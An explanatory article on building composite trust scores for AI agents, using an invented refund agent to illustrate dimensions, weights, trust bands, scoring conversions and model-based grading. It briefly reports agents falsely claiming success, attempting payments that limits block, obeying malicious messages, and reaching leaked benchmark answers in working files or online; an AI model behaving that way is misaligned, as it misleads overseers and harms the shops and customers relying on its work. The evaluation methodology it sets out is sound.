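# Composite trust scores for AI agents: dimensions, weights, trust bands and missing data

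## What a composite trust score is and what it is for

A composite trust score is a single number that summarises several measurements of an AI agent, such as how often it finishes its tasks, how often it breaks a rule, and how well it resists attacks. Organisations that run agents use these scores to decide how much an agent may do before a person has to check its work. By late 2026, cloud companies, identity-verification firms and academic groups had published scoring schemes. The schemes differ in what they measure, how they combine the measurements, and how they handle missing ones.

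An agent here is a language model together with its instructions, tools and permissions, able to take actions as well as write text. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in nearly the same way, as a model, planner, tools, memory and system prompt (the standing instructions). The trust score describes the whole configuration, so if an operator swaps the model or rewrites the instructions, the result is a different agent and the old score no longer applies.

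Outside buyers rarely get evidence at this level. Researchers at Cambridge, MIT and elsewhere maintain an AI Agent Index of 30 agents. Only four of the agents have formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, and 23 have no third-party testing data, according to Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*. Leon Staufer, lead author of the Index's update, says many developers report on the underlying language model but disclose little about the agent built on it.

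An invented case makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A shop runs a customer-refund agent, which reads a complaint, looks up the order and can pay money back. The shop has tested it and holds these figures:

| Dimension | Score (0–100) | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 92 | 460 of 500 tasks | 0.25 |
| Compliance | 99 | 495 of 500 tasks without a rule violation | 0.25 |
| Consistency | 78 | 40 tasks, run five times each | 0.15 |
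| Robustness to faults and rewording | 90 | 9 of 10 trials | 0.15 |
| Security against malicious instructions | no data | none | 0.20 |

Each row is a dimension, a property that the score covers. An indicator is the measured quantity that stands for a dimension. For example, nobody can observe compliance directly, so the shop measures the share of tasks without a rule violation. A weight is the number the shop multiplies each dimension by when it combines the rows into a single number, the composite score. The weights determine how much a gain in one dimension offsets a loss in another. With a weight of 0.25 for task success and 0.15 for consistency, three extra points of task success make up for five lost points of consistency. A trust band is a range of composite scores tied to a label or a set of permissions. The shop divides the scores at 41, 71 and 91 into four bands, which from lowest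 to highest are Probation, Supervised, Trusted and Autonomous. An agent on Probation may only read records, while an Autonomous agent can pay refunds, which people audit afterwards.

Consistency means that the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness means that it keeps working when a tool times out, or when a customer writes "end my plan" where the test case had "cancel my subscription". Both definitions follow Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who treat consistency and robustness as separate from capability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This is the basic reason to measure more than task success. An agent with a success rate of 92 percent may always fail the same 8 percent of tasks, or it may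 fail at random.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

The name "trust score" is imprecise, because the score should track trustworthiness, which is a fact about how the agent behaves, whereas trust is a state of the person looking at it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a widely used review from the study of pilots, ship crews and plant operators, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's behaviour, meaning what they let the agent do.

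Either trust or reliance can easily occur without the other. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a machine but leave it switched off because they have no time to engage it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls the reverse "reliance without trust". For example, a manager who thinks poorly of the refund agent might still let it issue refunds freely if the system blocks any above $20. In the model in *Trust Us*, a person forms an intention to rely by weighing their attitude of trust against the risk they perceive. Two shops could therefore read the same score, believe the same thing about the agent, and reasonably grant it different permissions.

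A score may misdescribe the agent, or the reader may believe more than the score supports. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses the term "trustworthiness cues" for any information that feeds a person's assessment of a system, including performance metrics. A composite score is a very compressed cue. The aim is calibrated trust, where the level of belief matches the system's actual trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. A practical test of a scheme is therefore whether the refund agent's score would fall if the agent started paying claims it should refuse. A score based mainly on the developer's reputation would stay the same, so any trust it produced would be unwarranted even while the agent happened to behave well.

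People's reliance on an agent does not show that it deserves their trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI system's predictions. If the shop's staff approve 98 percent of the refunds that the agent proposes, they may have good grounds for doing so, or they may be rushing to clear a long queue.

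### The decision and the price of each error

The standard manual on composite measures is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission issued in 2008. It puts defining what is to be measured before choosing data, under the heading "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and says that a composite is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose. The purpose of an agent score is to inform a decision, so the first step is to write that decision down. It should be as specific as "May this agent pay refunds before a person has checked them?", because a question like "Is this agent trustworthy?" is too vague to design for.

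The decision can go wrong in two ways, both long known in automation. People misuse a system when they rely on it where they should not. Lee and See recall the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People disuse a system when they reject what it can do, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. AWS's design guide *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes the same two problems for agents: full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, while read-only access leaves most of their value unused.

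Putting prices on the two errors takes very little mathematics. Let *p* be the chance that a refund is wrong, *L* the loss when a wrong refund goes out, and *c* the cost of having a person check one refund. If the person catches every mistake, paying without a check is cheaper whenever

*p* × *L* < *c*.

The refund agent broke a rule in 5 of 500 tasks, so take *p* as 1 percent, and suppose a check costs $3. In a shop where a wrong refund costs $60, the expected loss on an unchecked refund is 60 cents, so checking costs more than it saves. In a shop where a wrong refund costs $600, the expected loss is $6, so checking is worth the $3. The break-even point is a wrong refund that costs $300. The same test record therefore supports opposite decisions in the two shops, and nobody can judge whether a cutoff of 91 is strict or lax without knowing what a check and a wrong refund cost.

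The same exercise shows which measurements matter. The agent failed 40 of its 500 tasks, but an unfinished task only requires a follow-up email, whereas a refund paid against the rules loses money. An average that treats the two alike hides a difference that matters to the decision. The 1 percent also comes from tests with no hostile customers. Someone who finds a message that tricks the agent into paying will reuse it and share it, so losses under attack could be far higher than the formula gives for ordinary mistakes.

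A composite trust score is useful only when several properties affect the same decision and someone has to trade them off. If the decision depends on a single error rate, the operator should look at that rate instead.

### Three families in use in 2026

The schemes now in circulation fall into three families according to where their evidence comes from.

Some scores come from test runs, in which the builder gives the agent prepared tasks and grades the record. AgentAudit combines ten such grades into one weighted number. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead keeps an existing benchmark score unchanged and reports four further checks beside it. Two of these checks cover whether the agent claimed a success that the outcome contradicts and whether its score stays in the same band when it runs again. Tests are repeatable and can include attacks, so no one has to wait for those attacks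 to happen in live service. However, the test may not resemble the agent's actual job.

Other scores are calculated from operating logs and change as the agent works. AWS computes a weighted score over an agent's last 50 actions, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 1000 with five tiers. This evidence comes from the agent's real job, so there is none until the agent starts that job, and a short log often won't include a failure that happens once in a hundred actions.

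The third family, registries, relies largely on identity and reputation. SecureAuth (2026), a security vendor, has opened a public directory that lists each agent's verified identity, a trust score and governance data. Socure, an identity-verification company, is testing a score based on who stands behind an agent, what that party has authorised, and the history of the people and firms involved, as reported in Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026). Both descriptions come from the vendors themselves. The families also overlap. For example, HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft method, combines uptime, marketplace feedback and payment records with benchmark results.

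A registry score and a test score can measure different things even when both are called a "trust score" and run from 0 to 100. If a bank knows that a verified company stands behind the refund agent, it knows whom to hold to account when money goes missing, but it knows little about whether the agent will pay the right refunds. A website deciding whether to admit an unknown agent, however, may need exactly that information about identity. Help Net Security reports that Socure returns its three categories separately so that customers can pick what matters to them.

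### Credit files, seller ratings and country indices

The technique is not new. Builders most readily cite the credit score as a precedent, and *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a personal draft with no standing as an internet standard, explicitly models agent scoring on the credit bureaus. A FICO score, the usual American measure of consumer credit risk, is likewise a weighted composite. It gives 35 percent of its weight to payment history and 30 percent to amounts owed, runs from 300 to 850, and has bands from "poor" to "exceptional". But a credit score predicts one well-defined event, failure to repay, and lenders can check it against decades of loans, whereas there is no agreed equivalent event for agent scores to predict.

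A second model comes from online marketplaces, where earlier buyers rate a seller and later buyers read the ratings. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* describes how ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, applies this model. It has a registry for feedback from previous clients, along with registries for identity and for independent checks of an agent's work. Ratings help buyers partly because a seller is usually still the same person or business that earned them. An agent can keep its name and ratings even after its underlying model is completely replaced, so its past ratings are a less reliable guide to how it will behave.

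The closest technical precedent for a composite trust score is the composite index of countries. A 2006 review counted more than 160 such indices. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, for example, combines patents, internet access, telephones, years of schooling and other indicators into one figure per country. *Composite Indicator(s)*, a summary by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the simplest and most common form of index as an average of values first converted to the same scale. Most agent scores have this structure.

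Trust scores are also subject to the dispute over composite indicators, in which the OECD handbook describes two camps. One holds that a single summary figure can capture something real and gets the attention of decision-makers. The other would stop at a good set of separate indicators, because it regards the weights as arbitrary. That objection is hard to answer. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but it weights them by price, and no market sets a price for a point of consistency relative to a point of security. Still, a system that controls whether an agent can pay refunds must either allow the payment or block it. Someone has to combine the evidence in any case, and written weights can at least be disputed. This justifies computing a composite for the decision, but not discarding its components. Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score and advise practitioners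 to examine the individual metrics as well.

Two of the handbook's warnings apply to the refund agent. A composite may hide serious failings in some dimensions, and it may lead to bad policy if its builders ignore dimensions that are hard to measure.

### Which band does the refund agent belong in?

Multiplying each score in the table by its weight gives 23 points for task success, 24.75 for compliance, 11.7 for consistency and 13.5 for robustness. These add up to 72.95 of the 80 points available for the four measured dimensions. The other 20 points depend on a security test that nobody has run. If the agent followed every malicious instruction in that test, its composite would stay at 72.95, in the Trusted band. If it resisted all of them, its composite would be 92.95, above the cutoff of 91 for the Autonomous band.

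Even the score of 72.95 is less precise than its decimals suggest, because the robustness score comes from ten trials and one more failure would have lowered the total by 1.5 points. A cautious manager might reject both readings and argue that an agent with access to money and no security test should stay in the Supervised band whatever its score. The agent's developer would reply that it has scored well on every test it has been given.

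## Choosing the dimensions and measuring each one

The refund agent's score is obviously incomplete because it has no security result. The shop's other four results also depend on choices about which properties to count, what to record for each, and how to convert that record into a number from 0 to 100. The choice of conversion alone can move the agent out of the Trusted band.

### Four tests for a dimension

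A property belongs in the score if it is relevant to the decision, is observable, does not duplicate another dimension, and reflects what the agent does rather than what people have filed about it.

To check whether a property bears on the decision, the shop can imagine two agents that differ only in that property and ask whether it would give them different permissions. A refund agent that takes 40 seconds instead of ten annoys customers, but the shop wouldn't withdraw its right to pay refunds for that. It is harder to judge whether the agent should have to consult its records in the same order each time. An auditor who has to reconstruct a disputed refund wants a fixed sequence of steps, but Rabanser and colleagues, who measure this consistency, advise practitioners to leave the measure out for creative or open-ended work.

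Measuring a property requires a definition of failure that two people would apply the same way to the same log. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with such a definition, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence for the exact configuration in use. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it notices that its information is incomplete and passes the case to a person. If the refund agent deliberately handed 15 of its 40 unfinished tasks to staff, and the shop counts a proper handover as a success, task success rises from 92 to 95. A compliance score also depends on what counts as a failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists attempted and blocked prohibited actions separately from rule compliance. If an agent tries to pay $900 and a payment limit blocks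 it, the ledger shows no broken rule, but the attempt is some evidence of what the agent would do without the limit.

Even a well-defined count may not measure the property it stands for. Psychologists call the fit between the two construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to language models, where a benchmark score is an indicator and the ability behind it is the construct, which is what users care about. The shop's ten robustness trials are valid evidence only if their wording resembles what customers write. If the same employee wrote ten polite paraphrases, the score would still be 90, but it would be little evidence of how the agent handles an angry message typed on a phone.

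Kearns also shows how easily several indicators can end up measuring the same thing. Researchers applied the statistical methods of intelligence testing to benchmark results, hoping to extract separate abilities, but the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. If a trust score has five dimensions that all rise with model size, it is measuring one dimension five times. Correlation across agents is a useful warning sign of this overlap, though two properties can be correlated and still be different.

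Double counting can also happen within a single test record. If the refund agent pays the wrong amount, the shop may log both a failed task and a rule violation. Each lowers the composite by 0.05 points, so the one error lowers it by 0.10. The shop may want this larger penalty, since a wrong payment is worse than an unfinished task, but it should choose it deliberately. The two dimensions still measure different things, because an agent can complete a refund correctly after skipping the identity check.

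The robustness score has a similar flaw. Nine successes in ten altered trials is a success rate, so it partly measures task success again. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy. For the refund agent that is 90 / 92, or about 98, which would add 1.2 points to the composite. They also avoid double counting within a dimension. Two of their four consistency metrics describe the agent's path to a result. Princeton University's *Methodology* explains that a simple average would give that aspect half of the consistency score, so the two metrics together count for one third.

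### When paperwork raises the number

Collibra, a data-governance company, computes a trust score for each AI asset in a customer's catalogue. Its *Interpreting and improving the AI trust score of an asset* lists three criteria for an agent's documentation theme: an assigned owner, a description and a link to a use case. Meeting one criterion gives 40 points, two give 60 and all three give 100. The data integrity theme has two criteria. The agent must have a recorded link to a data source, and the data must have a tag for personal information, which counts whether it is set to true or false. Meeting one criterion gives 60 points and meeting both gives 100.

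An administrator could therefore raise the refund agent's documentation score from 0 to 100 in an afternoon without changing which refunds the agent pays. The score for a third theme, lifecycle progress, rises by 20 points for each stage of a five-stage process. Customers can inflate this score by advancing stages early, which Collibra warns them against.

No agent should run without a named owner, but ownership shouldn't earn points, because good paperwork could then make up for badly handled refunds. Collibra has a fair reason to include ownership, since it presents the score as a guide to gaps in maturity as well as safety, and an agent without a named owner is a real problem when money goes missing. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* has a milder version of the same weakness as Collibra's score. An agent with valid credentials, a registered identifier and a verified sponsor gets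 full marks on identity, worth 150 of 1,000 points, before it has done anything.

### Twelve metrics from safety engineering

The most complete published set of behavioural dimensions comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, process control and other fields where failures can kill people, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether people can tell when the system will fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). They split these into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

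| Dimension | Metric | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and tool calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy |
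| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and changed formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success carries more confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
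| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with the agent talking to a customer and changing a database. This is close to the refund agent's job. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where the settings allowed it, so the remaining variation came mostly from sources such as server load and rounding in parallel computation. They then reworded each task in five ways, including typos and abbreviations, injected tool faults, and changed data formats. After each task they asked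 the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

Reliability rose much less than accuracy over those two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and excludes safety.

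The individual metrics are more useful to someone building a score. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures and changed formats well, but reworded instructions still hurt several of them, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and on τ-bench most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they got wrong. A shop that checked only the refunds its agent reported low confidence in would therefore gain little over checking refunds at random. Incorrect charges and refunds were also the most common violation on τ-bench.

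In *New Paper*, their own account of the project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the metrics are somewhat subjective, but say they fixed the list before running the experiments, which guards against picking metrics to suit the conclusion. They also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

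The flat robustness scores are weaker evidence for the headline claim than the slow progress on consistency and discrimination. Two of the three robustness metrics are ratios that were already near 1 for most models, so they had little room to rise. The fault test also looks mild. It injects faults into 20 percent of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021).

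### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Errors in a test carry over into the scores based on it. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 and compared the results with those on the full set. Accuracy rose on the clean tasks, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Calibration improved most, because an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident when a wrong answer key marks it as failing.

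Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The way consistency is calculated may explain its result. If a wrong answer key marks five correct answers as failures, the runs still agree, so the task still gets full marks for consistency. A high consistency score is therefore not evidence that the test is sound.

Some errors on GAIA had the opposite effect. The Princeton team found that an agent could get the correct answers from a file in its working directory or from copies of the benchmark on the web. They closed both routes and removed the benchmark's name from file paths. In their audit, they also found that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. Those failures would also have counted as perfectly consistent.

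Builders therefore need to sort failures by cause before scoring them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* drops runs in which the test equipment failed, such as those with exhausted credit or a dead test environment, and scores the rest. This distinction is harder to make in the refund agent's robustness trials, where handling some outages is part of the job. The agent should be scored on whether it retries after a payment service times out once, but not on a run where the test database never started, which is the shop's fault.

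### What five runs can tell about consistency

For outcome consistency, let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. The task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in every run has *p* = 1 and scores 1. If it succeeds in half of them, it scores 0. Success in four runs out of five gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, which seems harsh for an agent that usually gets the task right. An agent that fails all five runs gets (0 − 1)² = 1.

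That last result follows from the definition, since an agent that always fails is consistent, but it makes outcome consistency dangerous to use on its own. On the dashboard, an agent with 16.7 percent accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, ahead of one with 71.1 percent accuracy and 0.71. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in about 19.5 percent of runs. It solved 10 tasks on every attempt and failed 83 on every attempt. Because the outcome never varied on those 93 tasks, the agent's outcome consistency must be at least 0.73.

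This problem also affects the composite score in the shop's scheme. A refund agent that answers every message with an apology and does nothing else would get 25 points for compliance because it breaks no rule, 15 for consistency because it gives the same result every time, and 20 for security because it ignores every malicious instruction. It would get no points for task success or robustness, but its total of 60 would still put it well inside the Supervised band.

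The real refund agent could have earned its consistency score of 78 by completing 28 of 40 tasks in all five runs, nine in four runs and three in three runs. The average is (28 × 1 + 9 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.04) / 40 = 0.784, and the success rate is 185 of 200 runs, or 92.5 percent. A second agent that always completed 37 tasks and always failed the other three would have the same success rate but a consistency score of 100. The shop should prefer the second agent, because staff can handle the three kinds of request that fail once the shop has identified them.

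An alternative, used in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), is the share of tasks that succeed in every run, which gives no credit for constant failure. On the record above, that is 28 of 40 tasks, a score of 70, which lowers the composite from 72.95 to 71.75. The apologising agent would score 0. Because this measure rises with task success, the composite would partly count success twice. Keeping the Princeton formula and showing its result beside the success rate avoids this, as long as readers look at both.

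Five runs also give only a coarse measurement. The possible values of *p* are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which the formula maps to just three scores, 1, 0.36 and 0.04. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reuses the measure with a minimum of three runs, at which the only possible scores are 1 and 0.11. Chance also distorts the score. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent on a task will pass all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33) and score 1 instead of 0.36. If its true success rate is 50 percent, the expected score from five runs is 0.20, although the true value is 0. Averaging over 40 tasks partly cancels the random errors on individual tasks, but it does not remove this upward bias.

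The coarseness has already led the metric's inventors to make an error. Their first version divided an estimate of the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. With four successes in five runs, the estimate was 0.20 and the maximum was 0.16, so the result was 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Every task with both successes and failures therefore scored 0, and the refund agent would have scored 70 instead of the 78 that the corrected formula gives. Four readers spotted the error. Princeton University defends the new version as a description of the runs observed. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the shop wants to know how the agent will handle next month's refunds.

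It helps to run an evaluation more times and to look at the results for each task as well as the total. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluated one coding agent five times and got an overall quality score of about 67, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But on 16 of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. It passed 15 of the rest every time and failed one every time.

### From a test record to a score out of 100

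The simplest conversion uses a plain rate, so 495 clean tasks out of 500 give a score of 99. The score is easy to check and always means the percentage of clean tasks, but good agents' scores cluster near the top. On the Princeton dashboard, 12 of 15 agents have compliance between 0.90 and 0.99. A refund agent that broke a rule in one task out of ten would still get 22.5 of the 25 points for compliance.

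Fixed anchors spread the scores out. The builder chooses a level that earns 0 and a level that earns 100, and places results in between on a straight line. If the shop regards anything below 90 percent compliance as worthless, then

score = 100 × (rate − 90) / (100 − 90),

and 99 percent becomes 90. The anchors carry the builder's judgement about what is acceptable, so they belong in the published method. Measures with no natural ceiling, such as response time, need anchors in any case. Collibra's steps of 0, 10, 50 and 100 for an unrated, high-risk, medium-risk or low-risk use case are anchors as well, though they describe the job and would be the same for a careful agent and a careless one.

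Percentiles replace an agent's result with its rank among peers. This may be convenient for choosing between agents, but it distorts the distances between them. On the dashboard, an agent with compliance of 0.94 beats half of the other 14, and one with 0.98 beats 13 of them, so a four-point difference in compliance becomes a 43-point difference in score. At the bottom, the 17-point gap between 0.67 and 0.84 becomes only seven points. The refund agent's rank could also change whenever another agent joined the list, even if its behaviour stayed the same, and percentiles would hide a general decline among agents.

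A deduction-based score starts at full marks and loses points for each fault. Microsoft's guide describes its compliance score as based on the ratio of compliant actions to all actions, but then calculates it by subtracting 50 points per violation from a maximum of 1,000, which ignores the total number of actions. An agent with 20 violations in its last 1,000 actions has a ratio of 98 percent but a score of 0, because 20 × 50 = 1,000. A new agent with one violation in its first ten actions has a ratio of 90 percent and a score of 950. The new agent scores higher despite having five times the violation rate, because it has taken fewer actions and so has fewer violations in total.

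The underlying mistake is treating a count as a rate. Pan and colleagues make the general point that a failure count means little without the exposure behind it, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work. Deductions are appropriate if the shop wants to cap its total losses this week, because the number of correct refunds doesn't change the losses from 20 wrong ones. But here the shop is deciding whether to check the next refund, which depends on the chance that it is wrong.

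The four methods give the following results for the same five violations in 500 tasks. The other dimensions are unchanged, and the untested security dimension counts as zero. The percentile method uses the 15 dashboard agents as the peer group, although they did different work.

| How the shop scores compliance | Compliance | Composite | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rate | 99 | 72.95 | Trusted |
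| Anchors at 90 and 100 percent | 90 | 70.70 | Supervised |
| Percentile (ahead of 14 of 15) | 93 | 71.45 | Trusted |
| Deduction of 50 in 1,000 per violation | 75 | 66.95 | Supervised |

Microsoft also deducts 100 points for each failed task. Under that rule, the refund agent's 40 unfinished tasks would reduce its task success score to zero, and its composite would drop to 43.95, less than three points above Probation. A developer who wants the agent in a higher band has an incentive to argue for plain rates, so the shop should choose the method before it sees the results.

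### Weighting violations by severity

Simply counting violations gives a missing greeting the same weight as a payment to a fraudster. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and count only the worst violation in each task. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity weight for those tasks, and subtract the result from 1 to get the safety score.

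Suppose four of the refund agent's violations were minor and one was serious. The average severity is (4 × 0.25 + 1) / 5 = 0.4, and the compliance score is 1 − 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.996. Severity weighting has raised compliance from 99 to 99.6, and it can never lower the score because no weight exceeds 1. The score would be 99.75 if all five violations were minor and 99 if all were serious. That difference changes the composite by only 0.19 points, which is far too little to reflect the gap between a missing greeting and a fraudulent payment.

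One problem is that the weights don't match what violations cost. A serious violation counts four times as much as a minor one, but a wrong refund of $600 costs ten times as much as one of $60, and a missing greeting costs almost nothing. A shop that knows its prices can weight violations by dollars lost and set anchors in dollars lost per thousand refunds. Microsoft's nearest equivalent counts failures on production tasks three times, which accounts for where a failure happened but ignores how much damage it did.

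An error's severity label can also change when its score is converted to a weight. In the Princeton study, a language model rated each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity and gave exposure of personal data as an example. The conversion then treated scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so an error that the model had rated as high counted at half weight in the safety score.

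### When a language model does the grading

Paying people to read thousands of logs is expensive, so builders often have another language model read them and mark the violations. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and list it as a limitation of their work. Recent comparisons with human graders give very different results on how good such model judges are.

*ShellBench* (2026) compared its judge with people on 278 decisions and found 89.9 percent agreement. The judge's failure verdicts on the safety criteria were less reliable than that figure suggests. People confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures, so seven agent runs had a safety failure on record that human graders rejected. *PROBE* (2026) tested compliance with written policies. Its judge marked 77 percent of 207 cases as violations, while human graders marked 20 percent. The judge raised 121 false alarms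 and missed four violations. The policies were clear enough that the two human graders disagreed on only one case.

Other judges make the opposite error and overlook defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) covers this problem in agents that handle real transactions over several turns. It argues that a builder who has measured how many defects the judge misses should correct the reported quality accordingly, rather than only print the miss rate beside it.

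The type of question explains part of the spread. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on narrow checks of coding agents, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions over a long log. Careful grading instructions seem to help. *ClawTrack* (2026) gave its judge a description of behaviour for each of five score levels and told it to grade each dimension independently, so that a good impression on one would not affect the others. The judge's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached 0.851, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three human experts agreed with one another at 0.874. The result is impressive, but it comes from 50 sampled steps rather than verdicts on whole logs.

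A builder can test a judge before using it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested candidate judges on two sets of 30 human-labelled items. To pass, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15 percent of its accusations. Only two candidates passed. By the same measure, people rejected 76 percent of the accusations in PROBE and 41 percent of those on ShellBench's safety criteria, so neither judge would have passed.

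For the refund agent, these errors change the price calculation. Suppose a judge reported the five violations in 500. If it caught only half of the real violations and raised no false alarms, the true rate is 2 percent, and checking pays off once a wrong refund costs $150 rather than $300. If it missed nothing but four of the five reported violations were false alarms, the true rate is 0.2 percent and the break-even point is $1,500.

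The shop also can't use an error rate from someone else's study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's errors can depend on the logs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. The shop needs people to read a random sample of this agent's own logs, including ones the judge passed, because those contain all the violations it missed. The shop can also use ordinary software instead of the judge for questions that software can answer, such as checking whether the amount paid matches the order by comparing two database entries.

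## Setting the weights and combining the dimensions

The shop combines its dimensions in a weighted average. If *s* stands for a dimension's score and *w* for its weight, then

composite = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₅*s*₅,

with weights that add up to 1. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Security has a weight of 0.20 and task success 0.25, so 0.8 extra points of task success make up for one lost point of security. That rate is the same everywhere on the scale, whether security slips from 95 to 94 or from 11 to 10. The weight also limits how much a bad result can hurt, since even a security score of 0 takes only 20 points off the composite.

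Suppose the shop now runs the missing security test with 20 malicious messages, and the agent resists two of them. Its security score is 10, and its composite is 72.95 + 0.20 × 10 = 74.95, or about 75. This puts the agent in the Trusted band, one step below Autonomous, even though it obeyed 18 of the 20 messages. The shop can respond by changing the weights or the rule that combines the scores.

### Four ways to set the weights

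Most composite indicators give every variable the same weight, which can disguise the lack of any empirical basis, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). Equal weights would give the refund agent 73.8, still in the Trusted band. The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the builder has grouped the measurements. If the shop weighted the twelve Princeton metrics equally, consistency would get a third of the total weight and safety a sixth, because the researchers defined four metrics for consistency and two for safety.

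Expert judgement is the usual alternative. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, such as 100, over the indicators. The OECD considers this suitable for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists overtax the experts. Experts can also disagree widely. Suppose the shop's sales manager gives security 10 points, its fraud analyst gives it 50, and both divide the rest in the shop's current proportions. The refund agent then scores 83 by the manager's weights and 51 by the analyst's. Averaging the two sets of weights gives security a weight of 0.30 and the agent a score of 67, which reflects neither person's view. Experts also need to be asked how many points of task success they would give up for one point of security, rather than how important security is, because the weights in the formula represent that trade-off.

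A third method derives the weights from the cost of failure. Suppose that, in 1,000 refund requests, each unfinished task costs $2 in staff time, each rule violation is a wrong refund of $60, and five of the requests are attacks that take $600 each when they succeed. One point of task success is then worth $20, one point of compliance $600 and one point of security $30. The shop currently gives task success and compliance equal weight, although by this count a point of compliance is worth 30 times as much.

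The shop can use the same prices to answer its question without a composite. At a security score of 10, attackers would take $2,700 per 1,000 requests, on top of $600 lost to ordinary wrong refunds. That is $3.30 per request, just above the $3 that a check costs, so the shop should keep checking. But most shops don't know all these prices, and the value of a point of consistency is especially hard to estimate. The value of a point of security can also change quickly, so a fixed weight won't stay right. If a message that fools the agent spreads until 100 requests in 1,000 are attacks, a point of security is worth $600 instead of $30, and the loss to attackers at a score of 10 is $54,000.

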